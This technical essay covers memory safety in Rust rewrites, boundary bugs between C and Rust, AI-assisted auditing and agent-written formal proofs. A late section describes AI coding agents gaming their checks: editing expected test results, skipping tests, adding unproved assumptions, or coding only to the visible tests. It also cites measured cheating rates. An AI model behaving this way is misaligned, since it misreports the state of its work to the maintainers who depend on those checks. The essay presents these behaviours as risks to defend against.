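A rewrite can also introduce errors that the old program didn't have. The `sudo` command lets a permitted user run programs as another user, often the administrator. Ubuntu 25.10 replaced the C version with sudo-rs, a human-written version in Rust. In November 2025 the sudo-rs developers fixed two vulnerabilities, neither of which was a memory error.

The first, CVE-2025-64170, could reveal part of a password. If someone typed part of a password and let the prompt time out, the characters appeared on the screen. The second, CVE-2025-64517, affected systems set to ask for the target account's password instead of the user's own. After the user entered a correct password, sudo-rs recorded the wrong account as authenticated. For a short time, the user could then run commands as other permitted accounts without knowing their passwords.

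The borrow checker has no rule against either mistake. Comparing the new version with the old `sudo` could probably have found both, but only if the tests waited for the timeout and ran two commands in a row as different users. A decoder that reads one file and returns one picture is much easier to compare.

Ubuntu has also adopted Rust versions of basic commands such as `cp` and `rm`. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) counts 44 security advisories for Ubuntu's Rust tools, none about memory bugs. The lack of memory-bug advisories is encouraging for Rust's memory rules, but 44 advisories is a lot for replacements of long-established programs.

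A translated library also needs maintenance. Two AI-written Rust versions of curl appeared in 2026, one of which reportedly cost $8,600. Stenberg is unimpressed because "writing code *once* was never the big deal". He points out that the agents could work from curl's code, documentation and thousands of tests, whereas curl came from years of decisions and feedback from users. This matters less for giflib, a small library for an old format, but somebody still has to maintain giflib-rs.

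### Errors at the boundary between C and Rust

C and Rust code can each be correct alone and cause undefined behaviour together. *"Rewrite it in Rust" Considered Harmful?* (2023) shows this with a function that adds one number to another twice:

```c
void add_twice(int *a, int *b) {
    *a += *b;
    *a += *b;
}
```

The obvious translation contains no unsafe block:

```rust
#[no_mangle]
pub extern "C" fn add_twice(a: &mut i32, b: &i32) {
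    *a += *b;
    *a += *b;
}
```

Suppose a C program sets `n` to 100 and calls `add_twice(&n, &n)`, so both pointers refer to the same number. In the C version, the first line changes `n` to 200 and the second doubles it to 400. In the Rust version, the compiler may assume that the `&mut` has exclusive access, as in Bun's `read_all`. It may therefore read `*b` once and replace the two additions with `*a += 2 * *b`, which gives 300. If the program uses `n` as the size of a buffer and later writes 400 bytes, it writes past the end.

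Safe Rust code can't make this call because the borrow checker rejects it, but the C compiler doesn't enforce that rule. A differential test that always used two separate variables would also pass, since both versions then turn 100 and 100 into 300. The test has to use the same address for both pointers, and even then a build without optimisation might return 400 and hide the problem. The fix is to accept raw pointers, which are allowed to point to the same memory. This makes the function safer but adds unsafe code, as in Bun's `picohttp`.

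Freeing memory at the boundary can also cause errors. The same paper describes rustls, a Rust library for encrypted connections, which gives C programs pointers to some of its objects. The C program must return each pointer exactly once, through a special function. If it returns one twice, rustls frees the object twice, even if all the Rust code behind the interface is safe. Calling C's `free` on the pointer is also an error, because Rust allocated the memory.

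The paper also warns about panics, Rust's response to errors such as a failed bounds check. In 2023, a panic that spread from Rust into C was undefined behaviour. Since version 1.81, released in 2024, Rust instead stops the program when a panic would leave an ordinary `extern "C"` function, so a malicious image could still crash the program.

To catch bad pointers, the paper proposes tracking every block that the C program allocates. Rust code at the boundary would have to check that a pointer refers to a live block of the right size and doesn't overlap with one already in use. *I want extern "fil-c"* (Kožar, 2026) proposes leaving the old library in C and compiling it with Fil-C, which adds run-time checks and a garbage collector and often needs few source changes. A memory error then stops the program. But Fil-C passes values between functions differently from ordinary C, so Rust can't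 yet call such a library directly. The checks also slow the library down, which giflib-rs avoids.

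## Memory errors found in Rust's standard library

The safety of a translated library like giflib-rs depends on the code beneath it. Nearly every Rust program relies on the standard library for strings, growable arrays, files and threads, and much of that library is unsafe code called through safe functions. In November 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab announced that it had found several memory errors there. It found them with Hyenas, a research version of MDASH, Microsoft's AI system for finding vulnerabilities. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that in some cases a program with no unsafe block of its own could trigger undefined behaviour.

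*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* counts about 7,500 unsafe functions in the library and another 3,000 safe ones that use unsafe code internally. The compiler cannot check some of the memory rules in these functions, so it depends on the programmers who wrote them to have followed those rules. Confirming that they did requires reading more than the unsafe blocks. Oxide (2026), a computer company, gives the example of `split_at_mut`, which divides an array in two at a chosen position. Its unsafe block is correct only because a line of safe code above it checks that the position lies within the array. Deleting that line would make the function unsound without changing the unsafe block.

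Bae had earlier helped build Rudra, a static analyser for unsafe Rust, at Georgia Tech. According to Georgia Tech, Rudra scanned 43,000 packages and found 264 previously unknown memory errors, including two in the standard library. Two of the patterns that Rudra looked for also appear in the FORGE findings: unsafe code whose author assumed that nothing would panic, and unsafe code whose author assumed that a caller's code would behave correctly. Specialists knew both patterns and had a tool for finding them, yet errors of both kinds remained in the standard library, the most widely used Rust code. The third pattern in the FORGE findings is unsafe code whose author assumed too much about the operating system or the C library.

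Older bugs in the same library show how each pattern works.

### A panic halfway through

When a Rust program panics, it normally exits its current functions one by one, cleaning up their values. It can also catch the panic and keep running. Unsafe code must therefore keep its data valid at every point where a panic could happen.

`String::retain` did not do this before version 1.49 of Rust. The function removes characters from a string, and the caller supplies a closure (a small function passed as an argument) that decides which ones to keep. This caller uses only safe code:

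```rust
let mut text = String::from("0èè");
let mut n = 0;
text.retain(|_| {
    n += 1;
    match n {
        1 => false,      // remove '0'
        2 => true,       // keep the first 'è'
        _ => panic!(),
    }
});
```

Rust stores text in UTF-8, where `0` takes one byte (30 in hexadecimal) and `è` takes two (C3 A8). To close the gap left by the `0`, `retain` copied the first `è` one byte to the left. It shortened the string only at the very end, and the panic came first:

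| Moment | Bytes in the string |
|---|---|
| Before the call | 30 C3 A8 C3 A8 |
| When the closure panics | C3 A8 A8 C3 A8 |
| If the closure had kept the last `è` | C3 A8 C3 A8 |

The middle row isn't valid UTF-8, because the third byte isn't part of any character. Rust assumes every string is valid, so other unsafe code may skip the checks. A decoder that skipped them could read the stray A8 as the first half of a character and pair it with the C3 after it. It would then treat the final A8 as the first half of another character and read past the end of the string. The repaired function ensures that the string's recorded length covers only valid text whenever the closure runs.

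The compiler accepted the old version because Rust's types do not record whether a closure may panic, and the borrow checker tracks ownership of the bytes but does not check whether they form valid text. RustSec, the database of security advisories for Rust, lists the same mistake in other libraries. In `qwutils`, for example, a function that inserts copies into the middle of an array could release an element twice if making a copy panicked.

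### A caller's code that changes its answer

The standard library's `join` combines several pieces of text into one string. It accepts any type with a `borrow` method that returns text, including types the caller has defined. Before version 1.52, `join` called `borrow` on each piece to add up the lengths, reserved that much memory, and called `borrow` again to copy the text. A caller could define a type like this:

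```rust
struct Shifty { asked: Cell<bool> }

impl Borrow<str> for Shifty {
    fn borrow(&self) -> &str {
        if self.asked.replace(true) { "x" } else { "abcdef" }
    }
}
```

The first call returned six letters and every later call returned one. If a program joined two such values with no separator, `join` reserved 12 bytes, copied only two, and then set the length of the result to 12. The other ten bytes held whatever was in that memory before, which could include a password from another part of the program.

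The signature of `borrow` guarantees that each call returns valid text, but not that repeated calls return the same text, and Rust's types can't express that guarantee. The code in `join` relied on it anyway, which was reasonable because hardly anyone would deliberately write code like `Shifty`. The fix was to set the length from the number of bytes actually copied.

### A C function that does not take the lock

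Environment variables are settings, such as the user's language, that a program receives when it starts. Rust's `set_var` changes one of them, and for years it was an ordinary safe function. On Unix systems this program could therefore contain a data race:

```rust
thread::spawn(|| env::set_var("LANG", "fr"));
let addr = "example.org:80".to_socket_addrs();
```

`set_var` calls a C function that may move the table of environment variables to a new block of memory. The second line looks up an internet address through another C function, which may read the same table. Rust's library protects its own reads and writes with a lock, but the C library doesn't use that lock. The lookup may therefore read the table while the other thread is changing it and follow a pointer that is no longer valid.

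As with Bun's call to libuv, the C function's declaration lists its types but not the shared tables it reads, so the compiler cannot detect the conflict. The Rust developers could not fix this inside their own library either, so they made `set_var` unsafe in Rust's 2024 edition, which makes callers responsible for using it safely. Projects on older editions can still call it from safe code.

The Rust developers have chosen to leave open some ways of bypassing memory safety through the operating system. On Linux, for example, a program can overwrite its own memory by writing to the file `/proc/self/mem`, and safe Rust can open and write to files. The developers regard this as outside what the language guarantees.

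### How serious such errors are

An attacker usually controls a program's input but not its source code, so exploiting the bug in `join` would require a program that already contained something like `Shifty`. Panics are a little easier to trigger, because if a closure panics on malformed text, whoever sends the text can choose when it panics.

FORGE's work on the Linux kernel, which is mostly C, had more direct consequences. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 33 published vulnerabilities and 38 merged fixes from those reports. The researchers also wrote eight exploits that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The kernel is far larger than Rust's standard library, so these numbers don't give an error rate for either language, but they do suggest that an attacker would look at the kernel first.

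Bae concludes that library authors still find the two familiar patterns difficult, and that automated search can now find errors at the boundary with the system. The second point seems more important for using agents as auditors. Rudra searched for patterns that its designers had described in advance. To find a mismatch between Rust code and a C function, a reviewer has to know what the C function does, often from its manual page or source, and language models can read both.

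### Confirming a finding with Miri

AI scanners also report errors that do not exist. Anthropic found that 1,587 (90.6%) of the assessed vulnerabilities its Mythos Preview model had reported in open-source code were real, which left roughly 165 false alarms. Others who submit AI-generated reports are less careful. The Rust Foundation, quoted in Slashdot's *The Rust Ecosystem Gets an AI Security Engineer in Residence*, complains that generating reports that "look plausible and are worthless" has become trivial, and that maintainers lose hours sorting them.

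Memory errors in Rust have an advantage here, because Miri can settle most disputes. Sergey Davidoff, who leads Rust's Secure Code Working Group, used GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex to audit widely used Rust packages. Davidoff (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code*, describes a simple procedure:

1. The agent reads the package and looks for a way to cause a memory error.
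2. It writes a small test that should trigger the error.
3. It runs the test in Miri.
4. If Miri reports undefined behaviour, Davidoff sends the finding to the maintainers with the test. If not, nobody else ever sees it.

For the unsound function `nth`, which reads an array without checking the index, the test could be:

```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]

#[test]
fn reads_past_the_end() {
    let v = vec![1u8, 2, 3];
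    library::nth(&v, 10);
}
```

The first line ensures that the test itself contains no unsafe code, so any undefined behaviour must come from the library or something beneath it. Without that line, an agent could call an unsafe function with a bad argument and get the same report from Miri, even though the fault would be in the test. An agent trying to produce a failing test might well do this, so a maintainer should check for it first.

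Davidoff says the procedure "completely eliminates" false positives. That is nearly right, but Rust's rules for overlapping references are not final. Miri can apply either of two proposed versions, and Davidoff had to switch to the newer one because the older one flagged code that is probably fine.

The procedure provides much less evidence about the findings it discards, since Miri checks only the test it is given. Miri could confirm the bugs in `retain` and `join` in seconds, but it cannot run the C function that looks up an address, so the race with `set_var` would need other evidence. Davidoff falls back on sanitizers in such cases. Miri is therefore least able to confirm errors at the system boundary, which FORGE describes as newly possible to find.

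With this basic setup Davidoff reported dozens of issues, none devastating. The most serious was an out-of-bounds write in `jxl-grid`, part of a decoder for JPEG XL images. It happens only on 32-bit machines with very large images, and Davidoff had already fuzzed the package without finding it. Those conditions suggest a size calculation that wraps around in 32 bits, as in `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`. A fuzzer on an ordinary 64-bit computer can't trigger this, but a model can find the multiplication by reading the source, and Miri can then run the test as if on a 32-bit machine.

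The Rust Foundation plans to do such audits more widely. Its new security engineer began by building a database of packages to decide which are most important to scan, according to the foundation's *My First Month as AI Security Engineer in Residence*.

### Errors in the borrow checker

The compiler is also part of the code that a Rust programmer takes on trust. On October 13, 2026, someone reported that the borrow checker had been accepting a kind of use-after-free for 11 years. The Russian forum post by shdown (2026), *В Rust borrow checker обнаружены ошибки, существовавшие 11 лет*, gives an example in about 20 lines of safe code:

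1. The program creates a value `q` that can hold a reference and also holds a closure. According to its type, any reference in `q` must stay valid until the program ends.
2. The program puts a reference to a short-lived list into `q`. The compiler should reject this, but it doesn't.
3. At the end of the block, Rust cleans up `q` first. The cleanup code calls the closure, which copies the reference to a variable outside the block.
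4. Rust then frees the list. The outside variable still refers to it, and the program prints what it finds there.

Owen (2026) explains in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* that the Rust developers treat the bug as high priority but say that exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code. A programmer is very unlikely to write such code by accident, but a hostile author can do so on purpose. A project that runs Rust code from strangers, or from an agent it does not trust, therefore needs a sandbox as well as a compiler.

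Agents have begun to find these holes too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways of using models to find logic errors. One is to ask Claude to prove informally that a program is correct, then examine where the proof fails. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found several dozen counterexamples when it tried to prove that the compiler accepts only type-safe programs.

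One five-line program borrows an element of a two-dimensional array and, while computing the element's second index, moves the inner array away and frees it. The borrow checker does not detect this, so the program is left with a reference to freed memory. Volunteers traced the fault to a change made in April 2019. Miri reports the use-after-free. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who is not a Rust expert, also had experienced Rust developers check the example before he filed it. About 178 similar reports were open in early December.

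Anthropic also tested its methods on 21 logic bugs in various programs that developers had already fixed. Claude rediscovered 11 by reviewing the code and 8 by attempting proofs. When the researchers told it which conditions the code was supposed to maintain, the proof method found all 21. An auditor that must guess what a function's author intended is therefore at a large disadvantage. This is a good reason to write down what each unsafe block depends on, which Bun's developers already require.

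### Memory errors per line in Android

In November 2025, Google's Android developers reported that they knew of one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Their historical figure for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million lines. The Rust vulnerability was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder, and they fixed it before release.

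The ratio of the two rates is 5,000, but Google claimed only a reduction of more than 1,000 times. This caution is sensible because a rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain. If vulnerabilities occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the expected count is about 0.03 to 5.6. At the upper end, Rust would have 1.1 vulnerabilities per million lines and the ratio would be about 900.

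The comparison has other problems besides chance. Researchers and attackers spent many years finding the errors counted in the C and C++ figure, and nobody had searched the newer Rust code for as long, which would make Rust look safer. But new code usually has more undiscovered errors than code that people have been repairing for years, which would put Rust at a disadvantage. The two languages also do different jobs in Android, and developers did not choose at random which components to write in Rust.

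Counts of published vulnerabilities have another bias, this one against Rust. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, points out that the two communities treat potential memory errors in libraries differently. A Rust library can receive a security advisory for a function like `nth`, which reads whatever index it receives, even if no program has ever passed it a bad index, whereas in C such a function is normal and a bad index is the caller's mistake. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?*, found that many of the published Rust vulnerabilities were mild cases of this kind. All of the vulnerabilities except one, a compiler bug, required unsafe code somewhere.

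A rate per line is also a poor measure for the standard library, because one error there can affect every program that calls the faulty function. Google published its figures before agents had searched much Rust code. Even if agents found nine more vulnerabilities in Android's 5 million lines of Rust and none in its C and C++, the C and C++ code would still have 500 times as many vulnerabilities per line.

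## Proofs and other checks to require before relying on the code

Low error rates like Android's come from code that people have already used for years. A team that wants to rely on new AI-written code needs evidence about that code itself. The strongest kind is a machine-checked proof that the code meets a written specification on all inputs, in which a small trusted program checks every step.

### From a precondition to a proof

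Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C, reads specifications from special comments. Here is a C version of `nth`, the function that reads the element at position `i`:

```c
/*@ requires \valid_read(v + (0 .. n - 1));
    requires i < n;
    ensures \result == v[i];
*/
unsigned char nth(const unsigned char *v, size_t n, size_t i)
{
    return v[i];
}
```

The `requires` lines are preconditions, which every caller must satisfy. The first means that the program may read the `n` bytes starting at `v`, and the second means that the index lies within the array. The `ensures` line describes the result.

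Frama-C turns the read in this function into a logical statement: for all `v`, `n` and `i`, if the program may read bytes 0 to n − 1 of `v`, and 0 ≤ i < n, then it may read byte `i` of `v`. An automatic solver proves this immediately.

The verifier then has to prove `i < n` at each place that calls `nth`. This caller returns the last byte of an array:

```c
/*@ requires \valid_read(v + (0 .. n - 1)); */
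unsigned char last(const unsigned char *v, size_t n)
{
    return nth(v, n, n - 1);
}
```

The statement to prove is now n − 1 < n, for every `n` that a `size_t` can hold. It is true for every value except 0. A `size_t` can't be negative, so subtracting 1 from 0 wraps around to 2⁶⁴ − 1 on a 64-bit machine, and the proof fails.

An agent could repair this by adding `if (n == 0) return 0;` to `last`. The solver can then assume that `n` is not 0, and the statement holds. The agent could instead add the precondition `requires n > 0`. That proof also succeeds, but callers of `last` must then rule out an empty array, and no tool checks callers outside the verified code. The right repair depends on what `last` is for.

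Loops are harder to verify because someone has to supply an invariant, a condition that holds before and after each pass through the loop. Finding good invariants is a large part of what made proofs so laborious. Verus, a verifier for Rust, works similarly.

### What agents have proved

The largest set of such proofs comes from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the study of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, turned 239 of the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications. A fuzz test is a short program that passes its input to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each specification requires the compiled program to exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A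 proof covers all of those inputs, while a fuzzer tries only some of them. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and the core of the Rocq proof assistant checked them.

A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Rocq checks the proof, so nobody has to read it. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML parser libexpat. The affected libraries were all in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, which is more evidence that well-fuzzed C still contains memory errors.

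Each proof covers only the code that its fuzz test can reach. Some proofs cover a version of the library that Claude had repaired first, so they don't apply to older copies. Claude failed on some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about C source code rather than compiled programs. liblzma is the compression library behind the `xz` format. Agents built the proofs over 1,595 sessions, but people had to approve every change to a specification. The work exposed undefined behaviour when the decoder receives no input. The result depends on stated preconditions and on contracts for functions that the researchers took from elsewhere.

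In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython, the C program that runs most Python code, into the proof language Lean. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent had to accept the result. So far 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, have passed. The work led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt memory from ordinary Python code.

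However, these proofs are about the Lean copies, and only the tests connect a copy to the C code. Andrews and Zhang also leave out code with "nothing to check", and give memory bookkeeping as an example. So the proofs probably wouldn't cover a mistake about which function frees a buffer, like the one in `fill` and `handle`.

OpenNET describes an interpreter for part of Python, which Claude wrote in Rust and then verified with Verus. The proof shows that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. To check the description itself, Anthropic ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs through both the interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases.

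### What people must still trust

A proof is only as useful as its specification. If an agent adds the line `requires \false` to a C function, Frama-C can prove anything about it, because no call satisfies the precondition. Real mistakes are less obvious. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an engineer at Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to have Claude formalise a software library, and got 16 bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet answer the question "is this code correct?" They think the hard part is now writing the specification and choosing the assumptions, which also applies to Keller's proposal. Both work for a company that sells verification, but the examples above support their view.

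Specifications are much shorter than proofs. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents wrote most of the proof that a processor design follows its instruction set. After one extension, the researchers reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand. An agent on the project first wrote a rule that made certain memory writes visible later than the processor might. It then changed the rule to allow what the processor does. That correction was right, but an agent that is allowed to change a specification to match the implementation can also change it to permit a bug, so a person should approve such changes.

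The checker can have errors too, as DemiMarie notes in a comment on LWN's *Firefox* (2026). In reply, jch explains that Rocq can write out a proof in a very simple core language, which a separate, much smaller program then checks. A false proof would have to get past both programs. Large checkers are riskier. Besides the errors in the Rust compiler, Anthropic's study of logic bugs found new errors in Linux's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel.

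Anyone relying on a proof about source code must also trust the compiler. The C compiler CompCert comes with a proof that compiled programs behave like their source code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of software verification. The liblzma proofs use CompCert's definition of C, so they should carry over to programs compiled with CompCert. Most people compile liblzma with GCC or Clang, which have no such proof. Agents may make verified compilers more common. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), a model wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for one stage of a compiler, with human guidance. A related proof of 4,200 lines had taken experts several months.

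If a proof covers the compiled program, people don't have to trust the compiler. But Anthropic and Theorem verified programs compiled for RISC-V processors, and most servers and laptops use x86 or Arm, so they run different compiled programs from the ones verified. The x86 instruction set is harder to describe precisely than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the company Zellic believes is the first published proof covering a whole Linux process running an ordinary 64-bit x86 program.

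Anthropic's proofs also assume a single thread, no libraries loaded at run time, and correctly working hardware. None of the proofs would rule out a data race like the one in `release`.

### A billion tests without a failure

Tests can't cover every input the way a proof or an enforcing analysis does. But under certain conditions, they can provide an estimate of how often the program fails, which a clean report from a bug-finding analyser can't.

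As in the giflib comparison, if n random inputs all pass, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a billion random inputs without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3 in a billion.

The rule applies only to inputs that come from the same source as the tests. In the double-free example, `handle` fails when `n` is 1, 2 or 3. If a team tests it with a billion random 64-bit sizes, the chance that they include any of those values is about one in six billion. The tests will almost certainly pass, and the bound will be correct for random sizes, but an attacker who knows about the bug can trigger it by sending a size of 1.

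A good fuzzer would try the input 1 early, because fuzzers favour small and extreme values. Fuzzing is better than random testing at finding errors, but its inputs are not a random sample of those the program will receive in use, so the rule of three does not give a failure rate after a long run without errors.

Even where no attacker is involved, a failure rate of 3 in a billion can be too high. A controller that reads its sensors 100 times a second handles 8.64 million inputs a day, so with that failure rate it would fail about once every 39 days. To support a claim of one failure per century, the team would need almost a trillion inputs without a failure, which would take one device 300 years. The team would also have to restart the count whenever the code changes, and agents can change code many times a day.

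For the same reason, tests are weak evidence that Lean copies of CPython behave like the original. If 30,000 random inputs give the same result in both, the copy may still differ from the original on one input in 10,000. Random inputs are also least likely to include Python's rarest cases, where Andrews and Zhang expect to find bugs.

### Memory safety enforced at run time

A team can also compile or run the program so that it stops when a memory error occurs. This works whether a person or an agent wrote the code, and nobody has to find the error first.

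Filip Pizlo's Fil-C does this for C and C++. It records which memory each pointer may use and checks that record at every access. When the program frees a block, Fil-C makes that block unusable, and a garbage collector reclaims the memory only after no pointers to it remain. In the double-free example, the program would stop at the second `free`.

Pizlo has put Fil-C's slowdown at about 1.5 times in good cases and four times in bad ones. A program compiled with Fil-C also uses more memory, and its libraries generally have to be compiled with Fil-C too. The slowdown and extra memory use would matter little for many command-line tools, but they could be too much for a video decoder. Fil-C also doesn't catch an overflow from one field of a structure into the next, because both fields are in the same block of memory.

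Hardware tagging requires fewer resources but gives a weaker guarantee. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, available in some recent phones, gives every 16 bytes of memory a four-bit tag and stores a tag in the unused upper bits of each pointer. The processor compares the two tags when the program uses the pointer. When the program frees a block, the allocator gives that memory a new tag, so an old pointer should no longer match.

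Four bits allow only 16 tags, so a bad pointer matches a random tag about one time in 16. An attacker who can try 11 times has about a 51% chance of at least one match. But each failed attempt normally crashes the program, so its owner has a good chance of noticing. Short overflows can also get through. If a program asks for 20 bytes, the tag covers 32, so a write up to 12 bytes past the end still has the right tag. The tags take up about 3% of memory.

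Both methods turn a possible takeover into a crash. In a comment under LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), chris_se calls this a huge improvement but notes that a crash can also be serious, depending on the system. A crash may matter little on a web server that restarts in a second, but it is much more serious on a flight controller.

### Review by a second agent

Sashiko is an open-source AI reviewer that a Google team built for the Linux kernel. It reads each proposed change along with the surrounding code and sends its comments to the developers. In *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue that review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects, so agents that write code faster are not enough to speed these projects up.

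Sashiko's developers tested it on changes that had passed human review and later needed a fix. *False positive identification rate* (Paf, 2026) reports that it caught about half of the bugs. That is a good result, since human reviewers had missed all of them, but about half of such bugs would still get into the kernel. The sample can't include bugs that nobody has found yet, and those may be harder for Sashiko too.

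Kernel developers disagree about how often Sashiko raises false alarms. Andrew Morton, who wants to make it a required step for memory-management code, points out that about 60% of its reviews identify a real bug. Lorenzo Stoakes objects that a review can contain several comments, so the share of correct comments is lower. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports 466 comments in 204 reviews of memory-management changes, or 2.3 per review. If 60% of those reviews contained exactly one correct comment each, only 26% of all comments would be correct. The real figure is probably higher, because some reviews will have found more than one bug.

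The same analysis found that 72% of the comments were about the change itself and 12% were about how it interacts with existing code. Comments about interactions may be the most useful for finding memory errors, since one function often frees memory that another still uses. Another 9% were about older bugs nearby, which may include memory errors unrelated to the change. About one in five reviews mentioned older bugs, and in those reviews such comments made up 28% of the text on average.

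Developers may also change code just to satisfy an AI reviewer. In November 2026 Phillip Lougher, who maintains the Squashfs file system, proposed 23 patches after a wave of AI reports. Most fixed real oversights, such as missing checks on data from the disk. But some of the code used 16-bit types where another developer, David Laight, thought 32-bit ones would be safer. Lougher (2026), in *Squashfs*, replied that the AI flags overflow if the type is 32-bit, while a 16-bit type shows that the value can't get that large.

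Laight objects that C does the arithmetic in at least 32 bits anyway and then cuts the result down to 16. If a 16-bit variable holds 65,535 and the program adds 1, the variable ends up holding 0. So a narrower type can remove the warning and leave a worse bug. An agent that has to resolve every comment might make the same change thousands of times without a reviewer like Laight to object.

### Checks that the writing agent cannot change

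An agent that writes code and also controls the checks has an easy way to pass them. It can do so with small edits that look harmless in a long list of changes:

- changing the result that a failing test expects, or marking the test to be skipped;
- adding a comment that switches off a warning;
- moving code into an unsafe block, or using a new library that contains one;
- adding a precondition, or an assumption that nobody has proved.

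The tools report success after any of these edits. Some are legitimate, as when Bun's developers changed a test because the Rust version could parse a file that the Zig version couldn't. Banning such edits would block useful work, but a project can have a script flag each one and require someone other than the writing agent to approve it.

The agent also must not be able to change the script or the settings. An agent that can edit a Rust package can delete the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which bans unsafe blocks. Deleting the line has no effect if the project passes the same rule to the compiler from a build server that the agent can't change. The rule covers only that package, so new libraries need their own check. For proofs, Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command lists every unproved assumption a theorem relies on.

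Keeping some tests secret from the agent also helps. An agent that can read all the tests may write code that handles little beyond the tested inputs, sometimes without clearly intending to cheat. A failure on a hidden test reveals this, but a test no longer works as a hidden one once the agent has seen it.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests, in which the best models cheated in very few runs and the worst in more than half. The tests are not a sample of ordinary work, where the rates may differ. Even if an agent cheats on only one change in 100, a project that accepts 500 of its changes should expect about five to contain a cheat, and the chance that none does is less than 1%.

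Good instructions reduce the problem, as they did with the stubbed functions in Bun. Restricting what the agent can edit is safer, because it works even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

### Memory-safe code that gives wrong answers

Code can pass every check for memory errors and still do the wrong thing. PNG images, for example, can store each byte as a difference from the average of two neighbouring bytes. A decoder in safe Rust might calculate that average like this:

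```rust
fn average(left: u8, above: u8) -> u8 {
    left.wrapping_add(above) / 2
}
```

A `u8` holds values up to 255, so 200 + 100 wraps around to 44 and the function returns 22 instead of 150. The image then has the wrong colours. The borrow checker, Miri and AddressSanitizer report no error, because every memory access is valid and Rust defines what `wrapping_add` does. Fuzzing for crashes wouldn't find the mistake either. The PNG standard requires the sum to be calculated without overflow, and a tool can check this only if someone states that requirement.

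Anthropic calls a mistake like this a logic bug, meaning that the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Eight of the 21 known bugs in its December 2026 study came from image-png, a PNG library written in Rust. The others came from SQLite and two compression libraries, zstd and Brotli. The researchers counted a bug as found if the model produced an input that gave different results in the faulty and repaired versions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*).

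When Claude Mythos 5 had only the source code, fuzzing with the model's help found none of the bugs, while the model's own review found 11. When the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug broke, fuzzing found one and review found 20. A symbolic executor, which searches many inputs at once, did little better than fuzzing. It confirmed only two of the 13 bugs that the model spotted by reading the code in that trial. These automatic tools work well for memory errors but found few of the bugs here.

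Models are quickly getting better at finding bugs. With only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 known bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. But Mythos 5.2 still missed six, so its review can't certify that a program is correct.

Proofs can catch logic bugs if the specification describes the right result, not just the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. A similar proof for PNG would have failed on `average`. But most programs have no such standard. The rules for a company's billing system, for example, may exist only in emails and in the memory of its staff.

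### Checks for three kinds of use

How much checking is worthwhile depends on who can choose the program's input and what happens if the program fails. The user of a private script chooses its input and can usually repeat the work. A network-facing parser must stay memory-safe on every file because attackers choose its input, so a low failure rate on random files is not enough. A safety-critical controller may face no attacker, but it can't just stop when a check fails, and testing alone can't show that it fails rarely enough.

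The table reflects the author's judgement of the evidence, and no standards body has endorsed it. The checks are reliable only if the agent writing the code can't alter them.

| Use | Checks to require | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A private script, which its owner runs on their own files | A memory-safe language such as Python; a trial run on copies of the files; a person reads the lines that delete, overwrite or send data | Wrong results that the owner doesn't notice |
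| A network-facing parser | Safe Rust, or a proof of memory safety, or Fil-C for existing C; human review of every unsafe block and Miri tests for it; continuous fuzzing, with comparison against an older parser if one exists; review by a different model; a sandbox | Logic bugs; crashes that interrupt the service; errors in the compiler or libraries |
| A safety-critical controller | A proof that the compiled program cannot crash and meets its safety requirements; requirements that experts in the machine have written or approved; evidence that every step finishes in time; long trials on the real hardware; a separate device that can bring the machine to a safe state | A requirement that nobody wrote down; hardware that behaves differently from the model in the proof |
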